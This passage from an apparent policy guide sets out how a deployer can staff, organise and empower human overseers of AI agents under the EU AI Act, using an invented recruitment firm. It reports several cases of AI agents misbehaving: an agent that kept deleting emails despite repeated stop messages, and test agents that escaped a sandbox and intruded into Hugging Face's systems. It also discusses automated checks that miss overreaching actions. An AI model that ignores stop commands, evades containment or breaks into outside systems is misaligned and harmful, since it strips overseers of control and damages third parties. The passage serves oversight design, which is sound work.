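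Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but reply that explanations can be wrong, can encourage misplaced trust, and require attention that overseers are already running out of. Better screen design also doesn't give an overseer any rest. Another objection is that better-behaved agents will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that today's rules require oversight now, and that training agents on people's preferences is unreliable if those people prefer output that makes them less vigilant.

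The most serious objection for staffing is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference is real, but experience may still help, and we have some data on what experienced users do.

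### Whether experienced users oversee better

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

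Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. If that is right, a low approval rate among the recruitment firm's overseers could be a sign of skill.

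The Decoder, a news site, interpreted the same data less optimistically, concluding that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Interruptions should also increase somewhat when people stop approving steps, because interrupting is then their only way to object. The users who reached 750 sessions may have differed from the rest from the start.

The figures also don't measure whether an interruption was useful. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have needed to intervene less, but interventions would also fall if they paid less attention.

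The reply is persuasive about how people should oversee agents, but much weaker on how many they can manage. A programmer who interrupts Claude Code usually watches one piece of work and knows what the result should be, whereas an overseer at the firm has 33 agents and has never met the applicants. The experiment with planted commands directly tested whether people caught something dangerous, and most did not. The firm can reasonably replace many small approvals with fewer, better-chosen interventions, but it has no grounds yet for giving experienced overseers more agents. It could test them with planted errors at a higher load and assign that load to those who find the errors.

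### Ways to cut the load

The firm can immediately reduce escalations by letting the agents do more without asking, such as answering common questions about interview times. But each permission also removes a person from cases that nobody foresaw when writing it. The firm should use its sorting of actions by harm and reversibility to limit these permissions.

It can also have software check actions first. Mitchell and colleagues would use such checks for properties that need no judgement, such as whether a licence number appears in an official register. Checks that involve judgement make more mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its automated check stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger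 but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

False alarms also take up time. At a rate of 0.4%, the recruitment firm's 2,000 actions an hour would produce eight false alarms, or about half an hour's work. The first stage of the same check, which is quicker and more cautious, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions when used alone. That would mean 170 false alarms an hour, nearly three times the firm's current number of escalations. The firm's rates would differ, since these figures come from programming.

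Pre-checks reduce the work by less than they reduce the number of cases, because they mostly remove the easy ones. Suppose they settle half of the 60 hourly escalations, and the remaining 30 take six minutes each instead of four. The overseers' workload falls only from four hours of work per hour to three, and the firm needs five seats to keep the average wait under a minute. The overseers also lose the simple cases that gave them a rest between difficult ones.

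Reviewing in batches reduces interruptions and lets overseers see patterns, such as the same missing licence in a dozen rejections. But one careless click then releases the whole batch, and an unusual applicant is easy to overlook among forty similar ones. Grouping related alerts can also hide exceptions. If the agents escalate 100 nurses because of the same faulty rule, a few may really lack a licence, so the overseer cannot approve them all once the rule is fixed.

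Software can instead choose which case an overseer sees next. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of doing this. Showing every robot in turn takes no effort, but urgent cases have to wait. For example, a guard whose screen cycles through the security cameras can miss an intruder. Letting the operator choose works better but takes longer as the fleet grows. Ranking by need saves the operator the effort of choosing, but it only works if the ranking is good. A camera system that ranks by movement will keep showing the guard trees swaying during a windstorm. The recruitment firm could rank cases by how soon the harm would become irreversible, and still pull some low-ranked ones at random.

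Finally, the firm can run the agents more slowly, or run fewer of them. Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot can go unattended for longer but gets less done. At half speed, the firm's agents would produce 30 escalations an hour, and four seats would keep the average wait to about 20 seconds. With three seats, overseers would be no busier than with six at full speed, but the average wait would be 1.8 minutes, because a small team copes less well when escalations arrive close together. Slowing the agents is the only one of these measures that doesn't reduce checking. But running at half speed halves their output, so managers will be under pressure to restore the speed before they have filled the seats.

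## Covering nights, weekends and absences

The recruitment firm needs six overseers on duty to handle the escalations from its 200 agents. The agents run 168 hours a week and a full-time overseer works about 40, so the firm has to decide how many of the six positions, if any, it needs to staff at night and on weekends.

### Whether someone must be on duty whenever the agents run

The case for having an overseer present at all times starts with Article 14(1) of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The firm's agents are in use all night, and an overseer who is asleep cannot override a decision or halt them. Article 26(5) also supports this, because it requires the firm to suspend a system that may present a risk. A firm that checked nothing until morning might claim it had no reason to suspect a fault, but that excuse is weak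 because the same paragraph requires it to monitor the system.

The argument against requiring round-the-clock staffing is that Article 14(1) requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, but doesn't specify who has to be at work. Article 14 also requires only proportionate oversight, Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources, and neither article mentions hours of duty.

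Proportionality can also increase the oversight a deployer must provide. Autonomy is one of the factors in Article 14(3), so agents that act alone at night may need more oversight than agents that wait for approval. If the instructions for use call for continuous monitoring, the deployer has to provide it, however it organises its staff.

### Trading algorithms and driverless vehicles

Two older sets of rules deal with this question directly. One is Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, whose *General Organisational Requirements* (2016) bind investment firms that trade by algorithm. It requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues". Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must do this monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.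 Authorities and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for use outside trading hours.

The regulation requires "a sufficient number of staff with the necessary skills" but sets no ratio of staff to algorithms. That wording is about as vague as the "necessary support" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act. The regulation is much stricter about when staff must be on duty, but many exchanges close overnight, so this requirement is cheaper to meet than it would be for the recruitment firm.

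Germany chose a looser rule for driverless vehicles. Under its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended to May 2026, each vehicle has a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. The vehicle must be able to drive without the supervisor watching it constantly, but the supervisor must be able to deactivate it at any time and must do so immediately when the vehicle signals the need. If the vehicle stops in a minimal-risk state, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place. The supervisor cannot go off duty without a replacement, because the vehicle's keeper must ensure that somebody performs these tasks.

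Even "at any time" has proved hard to define. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom complains that the implementing rules do not say whether a brief network failure breaches them. Bitkom also asks lawmakers to let a company act as technical supervisor, arguing that requiring a natural person makes large fleets inefficient. Deployers under the AI Act could not do this, because Article 26(2) also requires natural persons.

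There is little experience of the German rule in regular service. Kellerhoff (2026), in *9 Jahre Testmodus*, reports that Germany has been testing self-driving buses in public transport for nine years and that two former showcase projects have ended. According to Bitkom, a test permit in practice still requires a responsible person to be physically present.

The trading rules require real-time monitoring, so EU lawmakers can write such a duty when they want one. This suggests that the AI Act contains no general duty of this kind. The inference is not conclusive, because the Act covers systems as different as exam grading and power grid control, and a single rule on hours would have suited few of them.

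### A reading by type of action

The most convincing reading is that a qualified person must be able to respond before the agents can cause serious harm that the firm cannot undo. If the agents can do nothing of that kind overnight, the firm need not have anyone on duty. For the recruitment agents, this gives the following result:

| What the agents do without approval | When harm becomes hard to undo | Cover while they do it |
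|---|---|---|
| Screen applications, draft rejections | When the firm acts on the result | Nobody on duty, if a person reviews the results first |
| Send messages in approved wording | On sending, but the harm is usually minor | Software that pauses messaging after an alert, and a review in the morning |
| Book interviews | Within hours, when someone else takes the slot | An overseer who can respond within that time |
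| Send rejections | On sending | An overseer on duty, or no sending until morning |

Under this reading, a security guard with a stop button is not enough for the last two rows, because the guard could not tell whether a rejection was wrong.

No court appears to have ruled on the question by early December 2026, and a ruling is unlikely before the high-risk duties begin to apply. An authority could take a stricter view, particularly of a firm that had no way of learning about a fault before morning. The firm should write down its reasoning for each type of action and revise it if the Commission's guidelines on Article 26 differ from it.

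### How many people it takes to fill a seat

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time contract of 40 hours a week comes to 2,080, but nobody is available for all of them. Suppose each overseer has 25 days of leave, 10 public holidays, 8 days of sickness and 5 days of training:

2,080 − 200 − 80 − 64 − 40 = 1,696 hours

Filling one seat all year therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,696, or about 5.2 people, and filling six takes 31. With three shifts a day and a half-hour overlap for each handover, a seat needs 25.5 hours of work per day, which raises the total to 33. The two hours a week that overseers should spend screening applications without the agents' output would add about two more people.

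Breaks also increase the number of people needed. Seven American driverless-vehicle companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey, published together beginning with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. One of the companies, May Mobility, gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, besides lunch. That leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift of 7 hours and 45 minutes. If the recruitment firm did the same and kept every seat filled during breaks, it would need about 35 people instead of 31, before adding handovers.

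The number of agents per overseer on duty is easily confused with the number per overseer employed. The firm has 33 agents for each filled seat, but only six or seven for each person on the payroll. The same distinction applies to Waymo's 70 remote assistants for 3,000 vehicles. If they worked the hours assumed here, Waymo would need about 360 people, or one for every eight vehicles, to keep 70 on duty.

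Of the seven companies, only Waymo gives enough information in its letter to calculate a ratio, though it calls the ratio itself confidential. Waymo says in the letter, published with Interiano's, that it tracks requests for help by city and time of day so that it has enough staff. The ratio may therefore differ between a Saturday evening and a Tuesday morning. The recruitment firm should also measure its escalations hour by hour, because the assumed 60 an hour is an average.

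Keeping a first oversight seat staffed around the clock takes as many people at a firm with ten agents as at a firm with thirty. At a small company, those people may cost more than the agents save.

### Moving night work to the day

Holding cases until morning can reduce the number of staff needed at night. Suppose the software holds 50 of the 60 hourly escalations between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., because nothing irreversible will happen in those cases overnight. One overseer could answer the other ten each hour, but 29% of them would wait more than ten minutes. With two overseers, fewer than 1% would.

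The 600 held cases take 40 hours to review. The day's own cases take another 48, for a total of 88 hours of work between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Nine overseers supply 108 hours in that time, so nine day seats and two night seats are enough to keep up. That averages 5.5 seats around the clock, which still takes about 28 people.

Even this saving of three people depends on keeping the nine day overseers busy 81% of the time, well above the 70% limit used for the six-seat figure. With eleven day seats, they would be busy 67% of the time, but the firm would then need 34 people, more than if it held no cases. The held cases would also all be waiting at 8 a.m. If the nine overseers worked without a pause, they would need until about 4 p.m. to clear them, and an applicant whose case arrived the previous evening might wait nearly 20 hours.

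Holding cases moves work to other hours and can spare people from night shifts, but the total amount of work stays the same. Only fewer or shorter escalations reduce it. If better pre-checks or screens cut the need from six seats to five at all hours, the firm would need 26 people instead of 31.

### Five ways to cover the night

The firm can combine these arrangements. The staff figures use the assumptions above and leave out breaks and, except where stated, handovers.

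| Arrangement | How it works | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| Full shifts | Six seats filled at all hours | 31, or 33 with handovers |
| Standby | Overseers at home respond to rare alarms | Depends on whether standby counts as working time |
| Several time zones | Each office covers its own daytime | At least 31 |
| Restricted permissions | Agents prepare work at night and people release it by day | 28 to 34 with two night seats |
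| Pausing | Agents stop for 12 hours, so output halves | 16 |

Restricting permissions has the best support in the technical literature. Safin and Balta argue that the less opportunity people have to correct an agent, the less the agent should be able to do. An agent with read-only access can run almost without human involvement, even under strict legal requirements, because it cannot change any official record. This is a qualitative design principle that they have not measured, but it is consistent with interpreting the Act by type of action.

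At 8 p.m., the recruitment firm could withdraw the agents' permission to send rejections and confirm interviews, but let them keep screening candidates and drafting messages. It should disable their access rather than instruct them to wait. In the morning, an overseer should check a sample of the agents' work before restoring the permissions. Otherwise, the agents could send a whole night's mistakes within minutes.

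If nothing the agents could do at night needed an answer before morning, the firm could leave all the night seats empty. The day team would then have 96 hours of review to do in 12 hours, which takes twelve seats if overseers are to spend less than 70% of their time reviewing. That again comes to 31 people, but none would work at night.

Pausing agents at night deserves more attention than it usually gets, because they don't need to run around the clock to make good use of an office or a machine, as a factory does. If the vendor charges by the action, the firm could run 400 agents for 12 hours instead of 200 for 24. It would process as many applications with the same 31 people, all on day shifts. Candidates who write in the evening would wait longer for an answer, but the firm could avoid some of that delay by leaving simple messages switched on.

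### Working-time limits on full shifts

A roster that satisfies the AI Act can still break employment law. The EU's Working Time Directive (2003/88/EC) sets minimum standards, which national law implements and may make stricter:

- at least 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 hours, and a further 24 hours of uninterrupted rest each week;
- a break in any working day longer than six hours;
- an average of no more than 48 hours a week, including overtime, normally calculated over up to four months;
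- for night workers, an average of no more than eight hours in 24, and a free health assessment before they start and at regular intervals.

Night work that involves heavy mental strain is limited to eight hours in any 24-hour period, not just eight hours on average. National law or collective agreements define which work this covers. Someone who decides on ten applications an hour through the night has a reasonable claim to be covered.

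According to Interiano, remote staff at the American company Aurora work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. This roster would meet the general limits, because it averages 42 hours a week and leaves 12 hours for rest after each shift. But an employer could not use 12-hour night shifts for work that its country classes as heavy mental strain, unless an exception applied. Waymo, another American company, gives 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as example shifts. Each is compatible with the daily rest period, but a European overseer who finished at 10 p.m. could not normally start again at 5 a.m., because that leaves only seven hours for rest.

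Countries may allow exceptions to the rules on rest and night work for services that must run continuously, usually if workers get equivalent rest later. Hospitals and power companies are typical cases under the directive, but a recruitment firm that merely prefers to run its agents at night would have trouble showing a comparable need. Some countries also let individual workers agree to exceed the 48-hour average, but relying on tired volunteers weakens oversight.

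An overseer working alone at night is entitled to a break, but nobody else is there to take over. The firm must either have a second person on duty or limit the agents to drafting during the break.

### When standby counts as working time

Standby hours can count as working time even if overseers sleep at home until an alarm wakes them, so standby may be less cheap than it looks. The Working Time Directive treats every hour as either working time or rest, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled in several cases on which category standby falls into.

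In *Matzak* (C-518/15, 2018), a volunteer firefighter in the Belgian town of Nivelles had to stay at home and be able to reach the fire station within eight minutes. The Court held that this was working time because it very significantly restricted what he could do. Two judgments in March 2021 developed the test. In C-344/19, a technician at a remote television transmitter in Slovenia had to be able to return within an hour. In C-580/19, a firefighter in Offenbach, Germany, had to be able to reach the town boundary within 20 minutes, in uniform and with his service vehicle.

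The Court left both of those cases for the national courts to decide, but explained how. Standby is working time if the employer's constraints objectively and very significantly affect the worker's freedom to use the time for their own interests. A response time of a few minutes normally has that effect. National courts must also consider how often the employer calls and how long the work then takes, so standby with a longer response time can still be working time if calls are frequent. Constraints that come from the worker's own choices, such as living far away, do not count. The remoteness of the transmitter, which left the technician little to do in his free time, does not count either. The time a worker spends answering a call is working time even if the rest of the standby period is not.

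A short response deadline does not always make standby count as working time. In *MG v Dublin City Council* (C-214/20, 2021), a part-time firefighter had to reach his station within ten minutes of a call, but he could work as a taxi driver while on standby and did not have to attend every call. The Court considered that these freedoms could mean the standby period counted as rest.

All four workers had to be able to travel to a particular place. An overseer with a laptop doesn't, so the same response time is less restrictive, but they still have to stay sober, within reach of the laptop and close to a private place with an internet connection. An overseer who must answer within ten minutes can hardly go swimming or take a child to the cinema, so the firm should assume that this on-call time is working time. If overseers had an hour to respond and were called once or twice a month, their on-call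 time would probably count as rest.

If standby is working time, most of the saving disappears. Overseers who already work 40 hours a week could add an average of only eight hours of standby a week before reaching the 48-hour limit. A single standby post covering twelve hours a night, seven nights a week, would therefore need at least 11 overseers. They also could not work a normal day before or after a night on standby, because they would not have had 11 hours of rest. National law and collective agreements separately determine how much the firm pays for standby.

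Standby therefore works best behind agents that can stop themselves. Similarly, under the *General Organisational Requirements* for trading, a trading system automatically disables itself after a set number of repeated executions and stays off until a designated staff member re-enables it. At the recruitment firm, the software could stop all bookings after an unusual surge and call an overseer, who would have an hour to decide whether to restart them. If the overseer answered late, the firm would lose some bookings, but no more applicants would be harmed. Standby cannot replace the two night seats in the earlier example, because someone who receives ten cases an hour at home is working rather than on standby.

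### Teams in other time zones

A firm with offices far enough apart can cover the night with people working during their own day. In December, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Berlin is 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Auckland. In Manila it is 5 a.m. to 1 p.m., which is early but not a night shift. The firm still has the same number of hours to fill, so it needs as many people as before, and probably a few more because small teams in separate places find it harder to cover for one another.

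Waymo does this on a large scale. About half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to its letter in the same collection as Interiano's. If one site fails, the software sends that site's requests to another. Only a specialised team in the United States handles the more complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

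*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a critical report on the companies' answers, objects that assistants in the Philippines need only a local driving licence, although they influence vehicles on American roads. It adds that their connection has a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. It also cites an incident from an official investigation, in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. The report does not establish where that assistant worked or what licence they held, so the incident is not evidence against overseas staff in particular.

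A delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter in reviewing job applications, but local knowledge does. An overseer in Auckland has to know which nursing licences are valid in each EU country the firm recruits for, what discrimination law forbids there, and enough of the language to read the documents. The firm could copy Waymo's division of work by having the distant team pause faulty agents and settle routine cases, and leaving disputed rejections to the European office.

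If the firm gives a company outside the EU access to applicants' personal data, the GDPR generally requires either a Commission decision that the country's protection is adequate, which New Zealand has and the Philippines does not, or safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. The other country's working-hours law also applies.

### Handing over a shift

The agents don't stop when the overseers change, so the next team has to take over a situation that is still developing. The assumed half-hour overlap gives each pair of overseers time to go through a written record, which should contain:

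- which agents are running, slowed or paused, and what permissions they have;
- open escalations, in order of how soon the harm would become irreversible;
- cases held for the morning, and any that cannot wait that long;
- alerts during the shift, what the overseer did about each, and why they dismissed any;
- temporary changes to standing rules, who approved them and when they end;
- faults in the monitoring software or in the registers that the agents consult;
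- empty seats in the coming shift, and whom to call.

Temporary changes are the easiest item to forget. An overseer may raise an alert threshold at 4 a.m. because it is producing false alarms, and by the afternoon nobody remembers that it used to be lower. The *General Organisational Requirements* require trading firms to record what each material change to their trading software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. The same four details would be useful for changes to the agents' rules.

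The incoming overseer should confirm the main points aloud, check them against the live figures and sign for the seat. Until then, the outgoing overseer remains responsible. Without a clear moment of transfer, an alert that arrives at 5:55 a.m. can go unhandled because each overseer thinks the other has it. The firm should also avoid changing all six overseers at once. If two seats change every few hours, the other four overseers will always know what has been happening.

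### When a seat is empty

Employing 31 people provides enough hours over a year but does not guarantee six people on a given night. If each overseer is sick eight days a year, and illnesses are independent and spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the six scheduled for a shift is ill is about 20%. With three shifts a day, about four shifts a week will have at least one person missing. There will be more such shifts in the winter flu season, and several overseers may be ill at once.

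The firm needs to decide in advance what happens when a shift is one person short, because a shift leader facing that at 2 a.m. will be tempted to hope for a quiet night. Two absences would make the queue grow without limit.

A simple rule is to run no more than 33 agents for each filled seat. If one overseer is missing, the software pauses 35 of the 200 agents, so the other overseers are no busier than they would be with a full team. A single overseer could in principle keep 33 agents, but the average wait would be about eight minutes, and nobody could cover breaks. The agents should therefore only screen and draft when fewer than two seats are filled. If nobody is on duty and the firm has not planned for an unattended night, they should stop.

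The software has to apply this limit itself, by counting who is signed in and responding, because an absent overseer cannot report their own absence. It should allow a few minutes for a lost connection, but not an hour. The shift leader can then look without time pressure for a qualified replacement who has had their 11 hours of rest. The shift leader can also ask the previous shift to stay on for an hour or two, but should not do so regularly.

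Zoox, a robotaxi company, works in much the same way. In another of the letters published with Interiano's, it says it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

Under the *General Organisational Requirements*, trading firms' continuity arrangements must also cover staff being unavailable and include a way to shut the algorithm down, and the firms must test these arrangements every year. The recruitment firm could test its own arrangements by having two overseers sign out without warning on an ordinary night and checking that 68 agents pause.

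## Giving overseers the power to stop the agents

The qualified people on duty must also be able to stop what they see going wrong. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have "authority" but does not define the word. In a commentary on Article 14, presented in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), European law professor Melanie Fink treats authority as one of three markers of effective oversight, along with understanding of the system and a suitable working environment.

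To have more than nominal authority over a fleet of agents, an overseer needs a legal basis, a mandate from the employer, and the technical means to stop the agents.

### The legal basis

Article 14(4)(d) and (e) cover the means to override and halt the system, and Article 26(2) covers the overseer's authority, but neither article expressly permits an overseer to halt the agents against the employer's orders. In practice, the employer grants that power and has to put it in writing.

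Article 26(5) requires the firm itself to suspend a system that may present a risk. The consolidated text reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers* also requires the firm to inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay". After a serious incident, the firm must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

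Gardhouse and colleagues read the monitoring duty in this paragraph as passive observation. Even on that reading, someone has to carry out the suspension. If a fault appears at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and only the managing director may suspend the agents, they could still be running on Monday, and the firm would find it hard to explain why.

Most stops, such as pausing one agent to look at an odd rejection, are ordinary oversight rather than suspensions in this sense, and Article 26(5) does not require the firm to report them. Overseers would pause agents less often if they thought every pause would involve the authority. The firm should therefore let the overseer decide whether to stop an agent, and have a senior manager decide promptly afterwards whether the firm must notify anyone.

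### When one part is missing

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor. The advisers also had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.

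In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI, could not stop an agent from her phone when it began deleting her emails. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, which was running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of her messages, in which she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer. The agent stopped only when she ended all its processes there, according to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

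Nobody disputed Yue's right to stop the agent, and she noticed the problem within minutes, but she had no control that worked from where she was. She says the inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. She had set the limit only through a written instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete.

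In a larger study, *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, the analysis found no stop at all. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, as in Poland, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents, as with Yue. The 80% is probably too high for AI use in general, because a fault that somebody stops early may never become a reported incident. The recruitment firm could fail in either way, because it uses agents and they can do economic harm.

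In February 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled 681 professionals in those fields in Europe. 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. A fifth did not know who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm.

### A mandate for the recruitment firm

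The mandate should fit on one page, so that an overseer can consult it at 3 a.m. For the invented firm, it could assign the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or reverse one action | Any overseer on duty | One line giving the reason |
| Stop one agent, or all work on one occupation | Any overseer on duty | A message to the shift leader |
| Stop all 200 agents | Any overseer on duty | An immediate call to the shift leader and the responsible manager |
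| Restart one agent | Any overseer, once the cause is known | An entry in the handover record |
| Restart an occupation or the whole fleet | The shift leader and a second qualified overseer, jointly | A restart in stages, with checks at each |
| Decide whether Article 26(5) applies | The responsible manager or a deputy, one of whom is always reachable | Notice to the provider and the authority, if it does |

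One person can stop the fleet, but restarting it takes two, because stopping unnecessarily is usually less harmful than stopping too late. An unnecessary one-hour stop delays about 2,000 actions, most of which the agents can do later. If overseers spend that hour discussing a real fault before stopping the agents, those actions go ahead. Restarting can require two people because there is usually time for a second opinion once the agents have stopped.

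EDPS describes two ways for a second person to check a decision. One person can review what the other has decided, or both can judge separately without knowing each other's view. Separate judgment suits a restart after a long night, when a tired colleague may simply agree. Each person writes down what caused the fault and why it will not recur before they compare notes.

The mandate should also say when an overseer *must* stop the agents. Perez describes a man who fell at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026 and became caught in an escalator. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and this one was marked, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed it. He died ten days later. At the recruitment firm, a fleet-wide fault may appear on six screens at once, and each overseer may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The mandate could require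 whoever first sees rejections in an occupation double without explanation to stop the agents for that occupation, then tell the others.

An overseer can stop the agents' work on one occupation only if the software can tell that occupation's applications apart from the rest. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. An overseer who can only halt 200 agents or do nothing will hesitate over a problem that affects three vacancies. The firm should ask the vendor for controls that can stop work by task, agent, client or occupation.

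After training a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order, Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing about two and a half weeks after the withdrawal. The recruitment firm could also restart in stages, first with ten agents that only draft, then with all 200 drafting, and finally with permission to send. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume, so the firm has to write those rules itself.

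### When a manager disagrees

Suppose an overseer stops the agents from processing any nursing applications, but the manager of the hospital's account wants them restarted because the client expects a shortlist within two hours. If the manager can order a restart, the manager holds the real authority over the agents. Article 26(2) would then also require the manager to have an overseer's competence and training, and the firm could hardly claim that the overseer had the authority the Act demands.

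The mandate can settle disputes over a stop with a few rules. The stop stays in force during the dispute. The manager can ask for a review by a qualified overseer who is not responsible for sales, and the firm should name that person in advance for each shift. If the reviewer orders a restart, the reviewer signs for it and the overseer who stopped the agent can record an objection. The manager can always have recruiters complete the shortlist by hand.

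The firm's contracts with clients should allow for delay when it pauses its agents for a safety check. If a contract promises a shortlist within 24 hours and penalises lateness, every stop costs money and managers will press overseers to avoid it. The firm should also be careful about the targets it gives shift leaders. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees had to review automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but many processed them without a proper check. The EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

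### Protection from reprisal

The EDPS argues that overseers can act freely only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system. An explicit consequence might be a warning letter. Implicit consequences, such as a worse shift pattern or a remark at the annual review about being overcautious, are harder to prevent.

Article 87 of the AI Act gives overseers some protection by applying the Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a transfer of duties, against people who report a breach through the proper channels and have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It covers contractors as well as employees. If a person shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified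 reasons. Companies with 50 or more workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, but people may also go straight to the authorities.

However, the directive protects people who report breaches, and halting the fleet, for example over a false alarm, is not a report. A mistake by the agents may also not break any law, so there may be no breach to report. A firm cannot infringe Article 26 until the high-risk duties apply, although a report about a breach of the GDPR can already qualify for protection.

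The firm therefore needs its own clause. It could promise that nobody will suffer any disadvantage for a stop they honestly believed necessary, even if it proved mistaken, and that the firm will not count stops in performance reviews. To make the promise credible, somebody outside the overseers' line of management should check each year what happened to the shifts, pay and contracts of those who stopped the agents most often. If a manager tells an overseer to ignore a fault, the overseer should also use the formal reporting channel, because a spoken complaint is hard to prove later.

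### Stopping the agents step by step

The third part of authority is technical. Nannini and colleagues list the external systems that a recruitment agent typically uses: applicant tracking software, calendars, email and the internal staff database. They recommend that providers fully inventory an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. The deployer should ask for a copy of this inventory because it shows everything a stop has to cover.

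At the recruitment firm, a stop of the whole fleet could run as follows:

1. **Halt new actions.** The control software refuses every further action, whatever the agents try to do. This has to happen outside the AI model, since a message asking the model to stop may have no more effect than Yue's did.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The firm withdraws the keys and passwords with which the agents enter the four outside systems. Some access keys remain valid until they expire, so the firm should use short-lived ones or block the agents' accounts in each system.
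3. **Find everything the agents started.** An agent may have launched sub-agents with their own access, or scheduled 300 emails for 9 a.m. that the mail system will send whether or not the agent is still running. The software needs a list that links each of these to the agent that created it.
4. **Deal with unfinished actions.** The firm decides beforehand which kinds to complete, reverse or hold.
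5. **Save the evidence.** The overseer keeps the logs and, if it causes no delay, a copy of what each agent was working on, which may disappear when somebody shuts the program down.
6. **Confirm the safe state.** Somebody checks in the outside systems themselves that no new entries, bookings or emails are appearing. The agents' own report that they have stopped is not enough.
7. **Tell the people affected.** This includes applicants, client companies and the next shift, besides any notice that Article 26(5) requires.

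The software should carry out the first three steps together when the overseer presses one button. If the vendor hosts the agents, the button must work at 3 a.m. without help from the vendor's staff.

The fourth step needs the most thought. An unsent rejection can wait, but if the agent has entered an interview in the client's calendar and not yet confirmed it to the applicant, stopping there leaves the client expecting someone who doesn't know about it. The software could complete bookings that have reached that point and hold the others as provisional reservations, but it should never finish deleting anything.

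The seventh step goes beyond Article 26. The Act requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but Article 26 does not require them to tell a nurse that the system rejected her by mistake. The firm still has to tell her quickly if it wants to undo the harm, because she may accept another job.

Stopping agents at one point can leave their activity running elsewhere, and Perez adds that a capable system may work around an attempt to halt it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test with reduced safeguards found a way out to the internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which had full authority over the agents, traced the attack to them only four days later. A recruitment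 agent is very unlikely to do anything comparable, but the case shows why the people who run the firm's email and applicant database should also be able to block the agents, without waiting for an overseer.

### How much the agents do before they stop

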